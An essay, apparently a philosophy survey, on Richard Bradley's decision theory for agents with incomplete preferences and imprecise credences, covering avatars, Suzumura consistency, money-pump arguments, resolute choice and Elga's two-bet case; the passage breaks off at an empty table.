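# Richard Bradley on Choice over Time with Incomplete Preferences

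## Representing an agent that has not made up its mind

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose and how they ought to choose. Its normative branch concerns the conditions a rational choice has to meet when an agent has several options, is unsure about the state of the world and has some view of which outcomes are better. On the standard Bayesian account, the agent has degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, attaches values to outcomes, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average value. An agent whose preferences rank options this way is an expected-utility maximiser.

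Richard Bradley, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, works inside this tradition but thinks it covers too few cases. His book *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (Cambridge University Press, 2017) is about how an agent should believe, prefer and choose when it lacks precise opinions on things that matter to its decision. The title echoes a paper by Richard Jeffrey, one of his doctoral supervisors, and much of the book's machinery also comes from Jeffrey. In a draft of the book, Bradley (2015) describes the project as "a normative theory of rationality for the bounded".

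### Expected utility and the axioms behind it

Bradley illustrates the calculation with a choice between walking and taking the bus to an appointment. Walking will make you a little late, which you value at −1 whatever the traffic. The bus is worth 1 to you if traffic is light and −2 if it is heavy. If you think light and heavy traffic are equally likely, the expected value of the bus is (−2 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.5) = −0.5, which is better than −1, so you should take it. The bus remains the better choice until the probability of heavy traffic reaches two-thirds.

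Few people have such numbers to hand, and decision theorists do not assume that they do. They start from preferences and prove that, if the preferences meet certain conditions, numbers exist that represent them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the classic result for lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes come with known probabilities. It rests on four conditions, which Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, sets out in an introduction to the field:

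- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Offered a post in Leeds or a post in Lyon, it has a ranking, even if the ranking is a tie.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as cocoa, likes tea at least as much as cocoa.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change their order. If you prefer tea to coffee, you prefer a coin toss for tea or water to a coin toss for coffee or water.
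- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that probabilities cannot offset it. If you rank £100 above £50 and £50 above a broken arm, then some tiny risk of the broken arm, with £100 otherwise, is better to you than £50 for certain.

If an agent meets all four, its preferences match the expected values of some utility function, which is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. The statistician Leonard Savage also derived the probabilities from preferences, for cases in which nobody supplies them.

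Bradley relies on theorems of this kind, but he doubts that they can prove much to someone who does not already accept the Bayesian picture. He sees them as part of a longer process of adjusting general principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit. Completeness is the one axiom he rejects as a requirement of rationality.

### Jeffrey's measure of desirability

To apply Savage's theory, an agent has to describe its problem so that each act has a definite consequence in each state of the world, the value of a consequence does not depend on the state in which it occurs, and the probability of a state does not depend on the act. Bradley uses the purchase of health insurance to show how hard it is to meet all three conditions at once. Money may be worth more or less to you when you are ill, and buying the policy may make you careless, which changes the probability that you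 fall ill.

Jeffrey's theory, which he developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker, does without these restrictions. States, consequences and acts are all propositions, things that can be true or false, and the agent has a probability P and a desirability V for each of them. V(X) measures how good the agent judges it would be for X to be true. For propositions X and Y that cannot both be true, the rule is:

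V(X or Y) = P(X given X or Y) V(X) + P(Y given X or Y) V(Y)

So the desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways it might come true, weighted by how likely each way is, given that the proposition is true. *Judgementalism about normative decision theory* (Thoma 2019) uses the example "I own a mahogany boat". Suppose you value owning a sound mahogany boat at 10 and a leaky one at −5, and you think that if you owned one, it would have an 80 per cent chance of leaking. Then V = (0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × −5) = −2, so you would regard owning a mahogany boat as bad news even if you love the look of mahogany.

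Jeffrey treats an act as a proposition that the agent can make true at will, and he evaluates it with the same conditional probabilities. Causal decision theorists object that an act can be evidence for an outcome without helping to cause it. In *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, a reply to critics of the book, Bradley (2022) says that the philosopher James Joyce persuaded him that the causal decision theorists are right.

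### Preferences as judgements

Many economists define a preference by the choices it produces. In Bradley's draft, to prefer one option to another is to judge the first better, all things considered, with an accompanying disposition to choose it. The judgement matters to him because judgements, unlike bare patterns of behaviour, can be consistent or inconsistent with one another.

Bradley also thinks that rationality requires only consistency. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains except when they fall on a Tuesday, and called his preferences irrational. For Bradley, the man is irrational only if he himself accepts that a pain on Tuesday counts as much as a pain on Wednesday, because his preferences are then inconsistent. Otherwise he may be badly mistaken about what is worth caring about, but he is not irrational. Two rules link an agent's attitudes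 to its choices. Its preferences should follow expected benefit, as determined by its own beliefs and desires, and it should choose the available option it most prefers. Bradley calls the second rule the Choice Principle.

Johanna Thoma, also a philosopher at the London School of Economics when she wrote her critique, reads the book as committed to the view that only preferences rationally constrain choice, and argues that this is false. An agent must frame a decision before it can consult its preferences. Someone who has beliefs about the weather and thinks it highly relevant, but ignores rain when deciding about an umbrella, has gone wrong even if every preference in the resulting problem is consistent. All-things-considered judgements also rest on attitudes that are not preferences between complete prospects. When you compare boats, for example, you start from attitudes to properties such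 as price, longevity and looks. Suppose one boat has only properties you find dreadful and another only properties you find excellent. Thoma holds that it would be irrational to pick the dreadful one even if you had not yet formed an overall judgement.

Her remedy is to redefine preference as whatever the agent's own reasons support, whether or not the agent has worked it out. This would narrow the subject of Bradley's later chapters, since many apparent gaps in an agent's preferences would turn out to be unfinished reasoning. Real gaps would remain only where the agent's reasons do not settle the matter.

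In his 2022 reply, Bradley agrees that norms of framing exist and that attitudes to properties constrain preferences. But he denies having claimed that only preferences constrain choice, and says he considers that claim false. He argues that the Choice Principle needs to be supplemented with an account of framing rather than replaced. In his view, if an agent follows its preferences and the result is not best given its beliefs and attitudes to properties, the fault lies in how it formed those preferences. He adds that his framework can already express attitudes to properties as attitudes to propositions. For example, a liking for sweet pears is an attitude to the proposition that the pears are sweet.

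The reply works well for an agent that has judged wrongly, but it is less convincing on properties. In the boat calculation above, owning a mahogany boat had negative desirability even for someone who loves mahogany, because the calculation includes everything else that is likely to be true if you own one. Bradley can avoid this by considering more specific propositions, such as owning a sound and affordable mahogany boat. But then the specific judgements come before the general one, and Thoma's point was that people reason from the general to the specific. Bradley also says little in his answer to her about the agent that has formed no judgement at all, which is where the two accounts differ most.

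### Agents without an opinion on everything

Bradley regards Bayesian theory as essentially correct for an "unbounded" agent, one that is aware of all its options and all the relevant possibilities and has precise judgements of how probable and how desirable they are. Most agents are not in that state most of the time, and he says the theory is inapplicable to them rather than false. The published summary of the book's eleventh chapter, *Imprecise Bayesianism* (2017), lists four idealisations behind the unbounded agent: its attitudes are consistent, it believes all the logical consequences of its beliefs, it is aware of every relevant prospect, and it has a determinate attitude to each of them. Bradley wants to relax all four to some degree, which changes the kind of agent the standard of rationality applies to without lowering the standard.

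The idealisation that matters most for what follows is that an agent has an opinion on everything. In his 2014 introduction, Bradley gives several reasons why rationality does not require this. We often cannot reach a judgement or do not need one. Sometimes forming one would be a mistake, for instance when decisive information is about to arrive. Some goods may also be incommensurable.

Completeness is a common assumption partly because it makes the theorems easier to prove. Another reason is the idea that choices reveal preferences, so that people, who always end up choosing something, must have had a ranking. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, answers that someone who takes a banana when an apple is on offer has shown only that their preferences permitted the banana, and the apple may have been permissible too. Bales, Cohen and Handfield,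 in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that standard treatments, by insisting on completeness, count agents with gaps in their preferences as irrational and give them no advice, although such gaps are common in ordinary life.

### A set of avatars

Bradley models an agent with gaps in its attitudes by using many precise states of mind at once. In *Revising incomplete attitudes* (2009), he had already represented agents without settled opinions by sets of permissible probability and desirability functions. Each pair of functions in the set is an avatar, a fully opinionated Bayesian agent that represents one way the real agent could make up its mind. The real agent prefers one option to another only if all its avatars do.

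Suppose an agent is choosing between a secure hospital post (A) and a research post whose funding may or may not continue (B). A-minus is the hospital post at slightly lower pay. The agent has two avatars, one cautious and one bold:

| | A | A-minus | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious avatar | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Bold avatar | 7 | 6 | 9 |

The avatars can differ in either function of the pair. Suppose both value the research post at 10 if the funding continues and at 5 if it stops. If the cautious avatar gives continued funding a probability of 0.6 and the bold one 0.8, Jeffrey's rule yields 8 and 9 for B. Their disagreement about A comes from the value function, because the cautious avatar puts more weight on security. Bradley takes uncertainty about value seriously, and his draft gives the example of someone who knows every specification of a Porsche and a Ferrari but still cannot say whether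 speed matters more than comfort.

Both avatars rank A above A-minus, so the agent prefers A to A-minus. They disagree about B, which the cautious avatar ranks below both versions of the hospital post and the bold avatar ranks above both. The agent therefore has no preference between B and A, or between B and A-minus.

The agent is not indifferent between A and B. If the agent were, B would be exactly as good as A, and since A is better than A-minus, B would be better than A-minus too. It is not, because the cautious avatar ranks B below A-minus. Under indifference, any small loss to one option would make the other better. Here the avatars still disagree after a pay cut worth one unit on each avatar's scale. The hospital post would have to lose two units before they agreed on B, or gain two before they agreed on A.

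Averaging the avatars would hide all this. With equal weights, A and B both come to 8.5 and A-minus to 7.5, so the agent would be indifferent between A and B and would prefer B to A-minus. But the equal weights are an opinion the agent does not have. The agent might adopt one precise probability function (a proxy probability) for a single decision without believing it.

Bradley's 2015 note gives a test for indifference that uses only an agent's choices. If an agent is indifferent between two options, then on any menu containing both, either both are permissible or neither is. Suppose the menu contains A and B, and we add a hospital post slightly better than A, by one unit for each avatar. A is now impermissible because a better option is available, but B is still permissible, so the agent was not indifferent between A and B. Bradley admits that the test can mislead when the menu is sparse.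 Without such a third option, the agent's choices don't show whether it is indifferent between A and B or has no settled preference between them.

### Completing the preferences without contradiction

If an agent's preferences may be incomplete, we still need a condition that distinguishes harmless gaps from incoherence. Bradley proposes coherent extendability, which requires that the agent could fill the gaps with new judgements and reach a complete, consistent set of preferences without giving up any judgement it already holds. The agent with two avatars meets this condition because it can adopt either avatar's ranking and still prefer A to A-minus.

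Bradley defends the condition on practical grounds. An agent whose preferences cannot be extended in this way is certain to contradict itself if it keeps making up its mind for long enough. He concedes that this is not decisive, since the agent could revise an old judgement when the contradiction appears. He claims only that extendability is desirable other things being equal. The condition also explains why he spends so much of the book on unbounded agents. If complete and rational preferences must have some property, incomplete ones must at least be extendable to preferences that have it.

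In 1976 the economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced an exact test for preferences over a list of options. Preferences are Suzumura consistent if, whenever an agent finds the first option in a chain at least as good as the second, the second at least as good as the third, and so on, it does not strictly prefer the last to the first. Suzumura proved that preferences meet this condition exactly when they can be extended to preferences that are complete and transitive. Bradley adds that Suzumura consistent preferences are safe from money pumps, which are series of offers, known in advance, that lead an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free.

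The condition is weaker than transitivity, and Bradley thinks that it should be. He imagines a teacher who has only interval scores for three pupils:

| | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two students as equal in a subject when their score intervals overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is clearly better at maths and their English scores overlap. She ranks Bob and Carol equal, because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann's and Carol's scores overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol. Bradley thinks she may do so but does not have to. However, she may not rank Carol above Ann or equal to her, because either ranking would create a cycle containing a strict preference. Bradley has changed his mind on this, as he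 still found the grounds for transitivity compelling in the 2014 introduction.

Avatars that respected the teacher's judgements in this example would all rank Ann above Carol, although she has not compared the two. Any complete and transitive ranking that puts Ann above Bob and Bob level with Carol must do this. A set of avatars can represent an agent that lacks opinions, but it also attributes to the agent consequences of its opinions that a bounded reasoner may not have drawn.

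None of this settles how an agent should choose between options it cannot rank. Seamus Bradley, in a review of *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, finds it odd that the book models incomplete preferences with sets of probabilities but devotes most of its discussion of choice to rules that rank every option. He would prefer permissive rules that exclude some clearly bad options and leave the rest open.

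The 2015 note gives such a rule, which Bradley calls Strong Maximality. The agent strikes out every option to which it strictly prefers some other available option, then every option it regards as equal to one already struck out, and repeats this until no more options can be struck out. Any option that remains is permissible. The teacher with one prize to award prefers Ann to Bob and so strikes out Bob, then strikes out Carol because she ranks equal with Bob, and gives the prize to Ann. The agent choosing among the three posts strikes out A-minus and may take either A or B. Bradley proves that, for a finite set of options, the rule always leaves at least one option if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent.

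## Keeping to a plan when options cannot be ranked

Strong Maximality covers a single choice from one menu, but many decisions come in stages, often with new information arriving in between. An agent with gaps in its preferences can then take only permissible steps and still end up with something worse than it could have had.

### Decision trees and plans

Decision theorists draw decisions made in stages as trees. At a choice node, the agent picks a branch. At a natural node, the agent learns how some uncertain matter has turned out. At a terminal node, the problem is over. Suppose you can accept a job today or wait a week. If you wait, you will learn whether a grant has come through and then, whether or not it has, choose between two other jobs.

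A plan specifies a move for every choice node you could reach by following it. The job tree has five plans. One is to accept today, and the other four are to wait and then make one of two choices if the grant comes through and one of two if it does not. The continuation of a plan at a node is the part of the plan that remains from that node onward.

Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, model sequential choice using the theory of conditionals in Bradley's book. They call an agent dynamically consistent if every plan acceptable at one node has an acceptable continuation at every later node the plan can lead to. One reason for wanting this is that reversals can be expensive. An agent that prefers one plan now, but foresees that it will switch halfway, may pay a fee to commit itself to the first plan, which it would not need to do if its preferences were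 stable.

To compare plans by their desirability, an agent must first express each plan as a proposition. This is easy for a series of moves, which becomes the proposition that the agent makes them all. It is harder when a plan includes natural nodes, because the plan then has the form "if the grant comes through, take the first job, and if not, take the second". Whether the agent is dynamically consistent depends on what this "if" means.

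### What "if" means in a plan

The simplest reading of a conditional in logic is the material conditional, which makes "if it rains, I go to the museum" true whenever it stays dry or I go to the museum. A plan for both kinds of weather then amounts to the claim that either it rains and I do what I planned for rain, or it stays dry and I do what I planned for dry weather. Jeffrey's rule averages the values of these two outcomes, weighting each by its probability given that one of them happens.

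Suppose an agent is planning an outing, and rain is as likely as not. In the rain it can go to the museum (desirability 0) or the cinema (1). In dry weather it can go to the beach (10) or the lake (11). It knows its own habits, and thinks it 90 per cent likely to end up at the cinema if it rains and 90 per cent likely to end up at the beach if it is dry. Two of its four plans compare as follows:

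| Plan | Probability of dry weather, given that the plan holds | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Museum if wet, beach if dry | 0.9 | (0.1 × 0) + (0.9 × 10) = 9 |
| Cinema if wet, lake if dry | 0.1 | (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 11) = 2 |

The other two plans both score 5.5, so the agent adopts the first. But the cinema is better than the museum in the rain, and the lake is better than the beach in dry weather, so the agent will want to abandon its plan once it sees the weather, whether wet or dry. The plan scored well only because the agent rarely goes to the museum, which makes adopting "museum if wet, beach if dry" mostly evidence of good weather. Rothfus proved in an earlier paper that maximising desirability can be dynamically inconsistent on this reading, and Huttegger and Rothfus trace the failure to this kind of evidence.

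They replace the material conditional with Bradley's indicative conditional, which asks the agent to suppose that the condition is in fact true. It has two properties:

- The Indicative Property: "if X, then Y" is at least as desirable as "if X, then Z" exactly when "X and Y" is at least as desirable as "X and Z".
- Additivity: when the conditions exclude one another and cover every case, the desirability of the whole plan is the sum of the desirabilities of its conditionals.

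On this reading, "if it rains, cinema" ranks above "if it rains, museum", and "if it is dry, lake" ranks above "if it is dry, beach". The sum is therefore highest for the cinema and the lake, and the agent's habits no longer distort the comparison.

The general proof works in the same way, using both Additivity and the Indicative Property, neither of which is enough alone. It starts with a plan that has maximal desirability at a natural node. If one of the plan's conditionals were less desirable than an alternative with the same condition, then by Additivity, swapping in the alternative would give a better plan, which is a contradiction. So each conditional is the best available for its condition. By the Indicative Property, the condition together with the plan's continuation is then at least as desirable as the condition together with any other continuation. When the agent learns that the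 condition holds, it subtracts the condition's desirability from both sides, which leaves their order unchanged. Choice nodes present no difficulty on any reading of "if", because a plan already includes the agent's move there.

The "if" in a plan should be read as "if it is in fact the case that", not "if it were the case that". Huttegger and Rothfus imagine someone with very low self-esteem who considers what to do about an offer from a prestigious law firm. This person is sure that no offer will come, and would conclude from getting one that the firm was less prestigious than they had thought. They may think that accepting would be good if they were to get an offer, but also that they should turn the offer down if they do in fact get one. The plan should be to turn it down, because a plan has to guide someone who has actually received the offer.

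In his 2022 reply, Bradley endorses the project and calls it a fourth application of his conditionals. However, Huttegger and Rothfus's agent maximises desirability, whereas Bradley now accepts causal decision theory, and he notes that there is no account yet of a plan's causal expected utility at a natural node. He suggests averaging over the actions the agent might perform there, weighting each by the probability of the event on which it depends. Huttegger and Rothfus think their result matters to causal decision theorists anyway. Desirability still measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and they think this judgement should not reverse from one day to the next.

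The theorem assumes a single, precise desirability function, which ranks any two plans. It therefore does not cover an agent whose avatars disagree.

### A money pump against incomplete preferences

Take again the agent with the hospital post (A), the same post at slightly lower pay (A-minus) and the research post (B), and let it choose in two steps:

- Step 1: take A, or move on to step 2.
- Step 2: take B or A-minus.

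The agent knows all this in advance. It may move on at step 1, because it does not prefer A to B, and it may take A-minus at step 2, because it does not prefer B to A-minus. If it does both, it ends up with A-minus when it could have had A, which it prefers.

This agent is dynamically consistent in Huttegger and Rothfus's sense, because no acceptable plan becomes unacceptable along the way. At the start it has two acceptable plans, either to take A or to move on and take B. If it moves on, taking B is still acceptable at step 2. A two-way version of the condition would also require that anything acceptable later belong to a plan that was acceptable earlier. The agent violates this requirement, because taking A-minus is acceptable at step 2 although the plan of moving on to take it was unacceptable at step 1.

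Huttegger and Rothfus use a case with this structure to explain why they do not adopt the two-way version. They think it matters more that a rational agent can avoid inferior plans than that it is guaranteed to.

The agent's preferences allow the loss without forcing it. Cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, do force a loss in some trees. Bradley's statement that Suzumura consistent preferences are safe from money pumps holds only in the sense that they never require a losing move. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), which builds a rule for sequential choice on his work, proves that such preferences never force an agent into a sure loss when nothing is left to chance, even if the agent treats each choice in isolation. But the agent may still incur a loss, as it can in the two-step tree.

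### From a permissible loss to a forced one

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, concedes that the two-step tree is a poor way to make money, because the agent may take B, and then the exploiter has only swapped one post for another. Gustafsson still thinks the tree shows something about rationality.

Gustafsson first claims that moving on and then taking A-minus is an irrational sequence of choices. If the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order, at least one choice in the sequence must be irrational, since otherwise the agent did nothing wrong at any moment. The second choice cannot be irrational, because by then A is gone and A-minus is no worse than B, the only alternative. Here Gustafsson relies on what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that how rational an option is at a node depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach. So the first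 choice was irrational. And because the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what the agent does afterwards, moving on is irrational even if the agent then takes B.

The result is a rule of precaution. The agent must not pass up an option for a later choice that might permissibly leave it with something worse and cannot bring it anything it prefers. In the two-step tree, an agent that follows the rule takes A and loses nothing. But Gustafsson also has a longer tree, in which the rule makes the agent pay:

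| Step | Take | Or |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hospital post with one pay cut | Go on to step 2 |
| 2 | The hospital post with two pay cuts | Go on to step 3 |
| 3 | The research post at full pay | Go on to step 4 |
| 4 | The research post with a pay cut | Take the hospital post at full pay |

Suppose the cuts are so small that the avatars still disagree about every comparison between a hospital post and a research post. The agent reasons backwards. At step 4, either option is permissible. Going on at step 3 might therefore leave the agent with the research post at reduced pay, and could not lead to anything it prefers to the research post at full pay, so it would take the full-pay research post at step 3. Step 2 is then a choice between that post and the hospital post with two pay cuts, and either is permissible. Going on at step 1 might therefore lead to two pay cuts, and could not lead to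 anything the agent prefers to a single cut. So it must accept a pay cut at step 1, although it could have had the hospital post at full pay by going on at every step. Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires complete preferences.

This argument depends on the rule of precaution, which has odd results. In the two-step tree the agent can get B only by moving on, so the rule bars it from getting B. Yet Strong Maximality permits B when all three posts are offered together. The rule applies even to an agent that is certain it would take B at step 2. Gustafsson admits that this may seem puzzling, but replies that his argument assumes nothing about what the agent expects. He says a critic could block the argument only by claiming that an agent with a settled way of breaking ties would be irrational to take A-minus at step 2. That claim would contradict Decision-Tree Separability, so his case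 depends on that principle.

### Resolute choice

A resolute agent acts on an earlier plan even when its preferences over the remaining options would permit another choice. It decides at step 1 to move on and take B, and at step 2 it takes B because that was the plan. Gustafsson distinguishes six ways of being resolute and rejects them all.

Gustafsson considers it irrational for an agent to follow its plan against its present preferences, because those preferences already reflect everything it cares about. If the agent changes its preferences to suit the plan, it in effect admits that the old ones were defective. If it makes itself unable to deviate, it uses an option that the original decision tree does not contain. A second-order preference for steadfastness does not help either, because anything the agent cares about belongs in its overall preferences from the start. The agent might instead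 have an ordinary preference for outcomes that it reaches by sticking to its plan. Gustafsson answers that the reasons for the plan may have lapsed by the time of the later choice, and that merely having made a decision is not a reason to stand by it.

These objections are strongest against agents with cyclic preferences, which may have to choose something they like less to escape a pump. An agent with incomplete preferences needs only the sixth version, the Conservative Approach, which is to follow the plan unless it prefers to deviate. At step 2 it does not prefer A-minus to B, so it takes B. Gustafsson accepts that this never requires an agent to choose against its preferences, but objects that it is hard to see why deviating would be irrational. The only thing wrong with planning to take A-minus was that A was better, and A is no longer available at step 2.

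### Refusing anything worse than a rejected option

Defenders of incomplete preferences have proposed that an agent should never take an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. To follow this policy, the agent only needs to remember past offers. In the two-step tree, an agent that has turned down A will not take A-minus, so it takes B. In the four-step tree, an agent that turns down one pay cut will not accept two, and an agent that turns down the research post at full pay will not accept it with a pay cut. If the agent continues at step 1, it is sure to end up with one of the two posts at full pay, so it has no reason to accept a pay cut as a precaution.

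If the agent knows the tree, thinks ahead and has transitive strict preferences, the policy also never makes it choose a less preferred option. Suppose the policy rules out A-minus at step 2 because A-minus is worse than A, and the only option left, B, is worse than A-minus. Then B is also worse than A. An agent that thought ahead would have seen that everything at step 2 was worse than A and taken A at step 1.

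The condition that the agent knows the tree is essential. Suppose the agent turns down A in order to take B, but the research institute unexpectedly withdraws its offer, leaving only A-minus and unemployment. Both are worse than A, so the policy, taken literally, rules out both options.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers a better version, called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which compares whole plans. At each node the agent considers the plans that Bradley's Strong Maximality permits and discards any that were worse than another available plan at an earlier node. If the agent knew that the institute might withdraw, the plan "turn down A, then take B if it is still there and A-minus if it is not" can be acceptable from the start, and the agent may then carry it out.

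When chance plays no part, an agent that follows this rule satisfies the two-way version of dynamic consistency, because A-minus is no longer acceptable at step 2. The essay extends the result to trees with natural nodes, provided that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. This excludes cases like the outing, where dry weather was 90 per cent likely under one plan and 10 per cent likely under another. The restriction is unnecessary if the agent also reasons backwards from the end of the tree, with a suitable procedure for ties. The proofs assume precise probabilities, so they cover agents that are undecided about values but not agents with imprecise credences.

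### Whether past choices can matter

In an online exchange about the policy, Gustafsson called it a form of the Conservative Approach and repeated that an agent at step 2 has no reason to rule out A-minus. He added that the wish to avoid money pumps cannot fully justify the policy, because an agent can also avoid them by completing its preferences.

He is right, but the point also counts against the money pump as an argument for completeness. If two remedies work, the pump does not show that rationality requires either one. Gustafsson needs a separate reason to exclude the policy, and he says his defence of Decision-Tree Separability provides it.

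The principle has some intuitive support. Suppose two people have the same preferences and must each choose between B and A-minus. One turned down A this morning, and the other never had the chance to take it. Under the policy, only the second may take A-minus, even though they have the same options and preferences. Gustafsson regards the lost chance to have A as a sunk cost, like money already spent on a ticket.

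The economist Mark Machina gave an example in which the past does seem to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind who gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one of them. Once the coin has landed in Abigail's favour, she prefers to give the treat to Abigail, even though Benjamin's chance of getting it is now in the past. Gustafsson answers that the past matters here because the mother cares about fairness, which makes Abigail getting the treat fairly a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly.

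The agent with the job offers might also care about not having passed up A for A-minus. Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational to care about this for its own sake, and he acknowledges that this is a substantive restriction on what agents may care about. It is hard to see how Bradley could accept such a restriction, because if a man who ignores his pains on Tuesdays can be rational as long as he is consistent, so can an agent that minds having wasted an opportunity.

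However, the policy does not depend on any such concern. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz describes the two-step tree in terms that fit Bradley's avatars. The bold avatar supports moving on, because it ranks B first. The cautious avatar supports taking A-minus over B. Neither supports doing both, since both prefer A to A-minus. The agent loses because it follows the bold avatar at step 1 and the cautious one at step 2. Rabinowicz concludes that a sequence of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is. Gustafsson replies that such irrationality would be of no practical use, because it would not steer the agent away from the loss at any moment.

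But the policy does affect the agent's choice at step 2, because it requires the agent to take B. Bradley allows something similar for beliefs when he lets an agent keep one proxy probability throughout a decision problem. Attending to sunk costs is a mistake when it overrides what an agent now prefers, but here the agent has no preference between B and A-minus to override. Bradley observes in his 2015 note that when preferences leave several options permissible, something else has to explain which one the agent takes. A memory of rejected options can explain this at least as well as a coin toss, and unlike a coin toss it protects the agent from ending up with A-minus. The policy is therefore a reasonable habit for an agent with incomplete preferences, though this does not prove that an agent without the habit is irrational if it takes A-minus at step 2.

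## Choosing again after new evidence

The agent with the job offers was undecided about what it valued. An agent can also be undecided about the facts, and then new evidence may change its opinions between one choice and the next.

Suppose an agent thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is somewhere between 10 and 80 per cent. It cannot work out the expected value of a bet on rain, because each avatar gets a different answer. Bradley's draft describes two strategies for such an agent, making up its mind and using a different decision rule.

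### Making up one's mind for the occasion

An agent that makes up its mind adopts a proxy probability, uses it to maximise expected utility, and then returns to its range of opinions. Bradley considers two ways of selecting the proxy.

Under maximum entropy, the agent picks the function in its set that spreads probability most evenly over the possibilities. For rain, this gives 50 per cent. This rule is attractive because the agent adds as little as possible to what its evidence supports. However, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, point out that neutrality about some possibilities leads to strong opinions about others. An agent that knows nothing about a coin, and spreads its probability evenly over all possible sequences of 1,000 tosses, will be almost certain that about half the tosses will land heads.

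Under linear averaging, the agent takes the mean of its avatars' probabilities. Every avatar then has some influence, and if they all give an event the same probability, so does the proxy. Averaging only the two extremes gives 45 per cent for rain.

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) objects to rules of this kind. Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems wrong to insist on an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Elga argues that if the evidence doesn't fix a probability, it would be just as strange for it to fix a price. An agent that uses the midpoint of 10 and 80 per cent must value a ticket that pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste at exactly $45.

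Bradley can answer that the evidence determines neither. In his 2022 reply he says that the evidence does not determine the choice of proxy, though the choice is not totally arbitrary. On this view the $45 is a working figure, and another agent with the same evidence could reasonably use a different one.

### Choosing without a single probability

The alternative is a rule that works directly on the whole set of avatars. Strong Maximality is a permissive rule of this kind. A cautious agent might instead use maximin expected utility, which compares options by the lowest expected value any avatar gives them.

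The standard argument for caution uses Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". If only the money matters, no single probability function fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. Maximin fits both because it compares the bets by their lowest possible probabilities of winning. These are one-third for red and zero for blue, and two-thirds for "not red" and one-third for "not blue".

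Bradley argues in the book that these preferences are consistent with Bayesian theory, and so require no new rule, if people care about their chances of getting money as well as about the money. In his 2022 reply, he defends this against the objection that one can excuse any preference by redescribing the outcomes. The same concern for chances explains why people value fair procedures, and why success at a difficult task is worth more than success at an easy one.

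In the last chapter of the book, according to Seamus Bradley's review, the agent now has several sets of probability functions, ordered by how confident it is in each. It might be very confident that the probability of rain is between 10 and 80 per cent, but only fairly confident that it is between 35 and 50. It could then use the narrow range to decide whether to take an umbrella and the wide one to decide whether to hold a wedding outdoors. Peden and colleagues list Richard Bradley among the writers who let the stakes affect which set the agent uses.

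This lets an agent be decisive about small matters without being reckless about large ones. But the agent has to judge how much confidence each decision requires, and if the stakes change partway through a problem, it may use one range for the first step and another for the next.

### Two bets that guarantee five dollars

Elga argues that no rule for imprecise credences is acceptable. He imagines an agent that cares only about money and is offered two bets on a proposition H, one straight after the other:

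| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

The agent knows that both offers are coming and that it will learn nothing about H in between. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent would accept at least one bet, since refusing both is worse than accepting both whether or not H is true.

Bet A has a positive expected value if the probability of H is below 60 per cent, and bet B has one if that probability is above 40 per cent. An agent whose range for H is 10 to 80 per cent has avatars on both sides of each threshold, so a permissive rule allows it to refuse A and then refuse B. A cautious agent that considers each bet by itself must refuse both, because the lowest expected values are −$5 for A and −$7.50 for B. If it compares whole plans, it takes both bets and is guaranteed $5.

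Some defenders of imprecise credences accept that an agent may refuse both bets. Isaac Levi held that an agent has no duty to use the same probability function for both choices. Elga finds this implausible but says he has no further argument against it. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that an agent with imprecise credences can choose reasonably without them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), they also object that one could use his argument to show that no two goods are ever incommensurable. Other critics found a rule for imprecise credences that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum.

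The case has the same structure as the two-step choice of jobs. Every avatar prefers taking both bets to refusing both, so an agent that remembers what it has turned down can refuse A and then take B. Elga replies that someone who cares only about money should not let their decision about B depend on whether they took A. This is close to Gustafsson's complaint about resolute choice.

An agent that uses a proxy does not need to remember anything. Every probability is below 60 per cent or above 40 per cent, so any single proxy makes at least one of the bets attractive. Since the agent learns nothing between the offers, a fixed selection rule gives it the same proxy both times.

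### A sure loss from changing proxies

This protection can fail if the agent learns something between its choices. In *How to be imprecise and yet immune to sure loss*, Steele (2021) argues against Bradley that an agent who drops its proxy after each decision can suffer a sure loss over time, and so does not necessarily act like a precise Bayesian.

Let H be a good harvest and E a wet spring, and suppose the agent has two avatars with different priors, meaning probabilities before any evidence comes in:

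| | H and E | not-H and E | H and not-E | not-H and not-E | H given E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
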